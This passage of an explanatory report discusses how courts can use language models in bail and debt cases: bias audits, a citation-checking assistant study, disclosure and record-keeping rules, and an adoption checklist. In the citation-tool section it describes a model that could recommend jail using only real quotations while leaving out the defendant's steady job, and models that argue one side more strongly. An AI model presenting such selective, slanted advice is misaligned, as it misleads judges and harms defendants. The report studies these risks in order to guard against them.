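The gap between the groups has widened by 4.4 points, with a margin of error of about 3.2 points if the files are independent. Comparing each judge with their own earlier view takes far fewer cases than comparing different judges. Judges might have changed some of their views on second thought, so the court should also have them reconsider a random set of files without advice.

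A judge can also ask the model to argue both sides, which should reduce the risk that it only supplies reasons for what the judge already thinks. But a biased model may write a stronger argument for one side, and Suttle and Lillis found that the order of the arguments can change a model's ruling. The judge should therefore ask for the two arguments in separate conversations. No experiment described here has tested whether this makes judges' decisions fairer.

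A second model helps only if it has different biases. Suppose two models each wrongly recommend jail because of the defendant's name in 10 per cent of minority defendants' files. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1 per cent of these files, and the judge will see them disagree in another 18 per cent. If they make the same errors, both will be wrong in 10 per cent and the judge will see no disagreement. Models from different developers often rank countries alike, so for some biases the share of files in which both are wrong may be closer to 10 per cent.

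AlgorithmWatch supports trying several prompts for the same question, and Germany's federal guidelines recommend it. This can reveal that an answer depends on a detail of wording. But it lets the user keep the answer they like best, so a court should fix the set of prompts in advance.

### Tools that must cite the file

The Stanford assistant has the best experimental support of these measures. For each legal requirement, it finds relevant pages in the case file and has the model pick out quotations and tables. A program then looks for each one in the original document and discards any it can't find. The model writes a recommendation only after this check, with links to the passages that remain.

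The assistant improved the law students' accuracy more on some tasks than on others. Errors fell by 53 per cent when students verified how much the debtor owed at the time the original creditor wrote off the debt, and by 47 per cent when they checked the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing. Errors fell by 5 per cent, which could be chance, when students compared the amounts in two short documents. The assistant was most useful when finding a fact took much longer than checking it.

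The students didn't simply copy the assistant either. They were right about the payment date 88 per cent of the time with its help and 78 per cent without it, while the assistant alone was right 86 per cent of the time.

The citation check confirms that a quotation exists, but not that it is the most important passage. This matters little when the question is whether a creditor filed a signed declaration. In a bail case, however, a tool could recommend jail using only real quotations and omitting the defendant's steady job. Worledge and colleagues suggest that their factual questions left little room for bias, unlike requests for open-ended opinions. A citation requirement is therefore a good reason to use a tool for factual checks, but not to trust its recommendation on a question of judgment.

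The students also used the assistant for only a few hours. People may check its answers less carefully after months of finding most of them correct, which is partly why the researchers plan a year-long study at the court before it adopts the assistant permanently.

### Disclosure and records

Judges in England and Wales have no general duty to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. The US interim guidance recommends that users consider whether to disclose AI use. In Brazil, judges may choose whether to mention in a ruling that they used generative AI to help write it, but the court's internal system must automatically record that use.

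Parties may face stricter rules on AI use. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, recommended that witnesses and experts declare whether they used AI to prepare statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). In the United States, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that concerns about the burden on litigators and the definition of AI have stalled new court rules, and that officials are close to shelving the main project.

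A label disclosing the use of AI can prompt readers to ask how the court used it, but they need more detail to find out. "The court used AI in preparing this judgment" could refer to a spelling check or to the whole decision. If most judgments carry the same sentence, readers will learn to ignore it. The Colombian judge's disclosure was more useful because it included the questions put to the AI and its answers.

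Keeping prompts makes later audits possible, but it can conflict with privacy. The English guidance advises judges to turn off the chat history in public chatbots so that conversations will be deleted after 30 days. This protects confidential information but also destroys the evidence a bias audit would need. A court can avoid the conflict by providing its own tool and keeping the records on its own secure system.

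Somebody also needs to read the records across many cases, because a single reply can't reveal a shared slant. Brazil gives its bar association and prosecutors access to audit reports, so people outside the court can look for such patterns.

### The case against heavy restriction

Keeping language models out of court would not make the courts unbiased. Worledge and colleagues examined 100 debt cases in which a California court had ruled for the creditor. They found 37 with errors the creditor should have corrected before the ruling, four in which the court should have awarded less, and four in which it should not have ruled for the creditor at all. Defendants respond in fewer than 9 per cent of such cases in California, so usually nobody else catches the mistakes. The researchers estimate that the court may issue many hundreds of such erroneous judgments every year.

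Restricting language models can also make courts harder to use. In one US federal appeals court, people without lawyers filed 49 per cent of appeals last year, often with handwritten documents. The court now uses AI to turn these into readable text, InternetUA reports. A ban on all language models could stop this work, even though transcription leaves very little room for a value bias.

Delay harms people too. Suppose a tool lets a court decide 1,000 bail cases in eight days each instead of ten, and the court releases 600 of the defendants. Together they spend 1,200 fewer days in jail. If the tool's bias also leads the court to jail five minority defendants for 60 days each when it would otherwise have released them, that adds 300 days. Total jail time still falls by 900 days, but that doesn't justify discriminating against five people. The court should look for a way to keep most of the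 speed without the biased advice, such as by using the tool to prepare chronologies but not to recommend outcomes.

Strict bans may push judges towards private chatbots, which the court cannot test or monitor. The case for restriction is strongest for open-ended recommendations about people, because these leave the most room for value bias and are the hardest to check.

### A checklist for adopting a tool

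Suppose a court wants a language model to summarise bail files. It could proceed as follows:

1. Define the task. Judges may use the tool for a one-page summary but may not ask whether to release the defendant. They must still read the file.
2. Look for a simpler solution. CEPEJ recommends generative AI only where other methods are ineffective or inefficient. The court designs a form that always lists employment, convictions and missed court dates in the same order, and has the model fill it in. The model no longer chooses what comes first.
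3. Agree on terms with the supplier. The supplier must identify the model's version, disclose its hidden instructions, give notice of changes and allow the court to publish its own tests.
4. Set a limit before testing. The court will reject the tool if the audit can't rule out a gap of more than three percentage points between ethnic groups.
5. Run the audit. The court submits 1,500 files under a minority name and a majority name, and checks whether each summary leaves out a fact in the defendant's favour. This happens only under the minority name in 125 files and only under the majority name in 115. The gap is 0.7 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 2.7, so the tool passes. The court then repeats the audit for sex and religion.
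6. Measure the effect on judges. In a random sample of cases, judges read the file and record a provisional decision before they open the summary.
7. Keep the records. The court stores each prompt, reply, model version and case number on its own system, and decides in advance when auditors and appellants may see them.
8. Start with half of the judges, chosen by lot, and compare their decisions with those of the other half. A small court will detect only large differences this way, so it should pool its results with other courts.
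9. Give a named person the power to turn the tool off. That person suspends it if the supplier changes the model without notice, and brings it back only after the new version passes the same audit.
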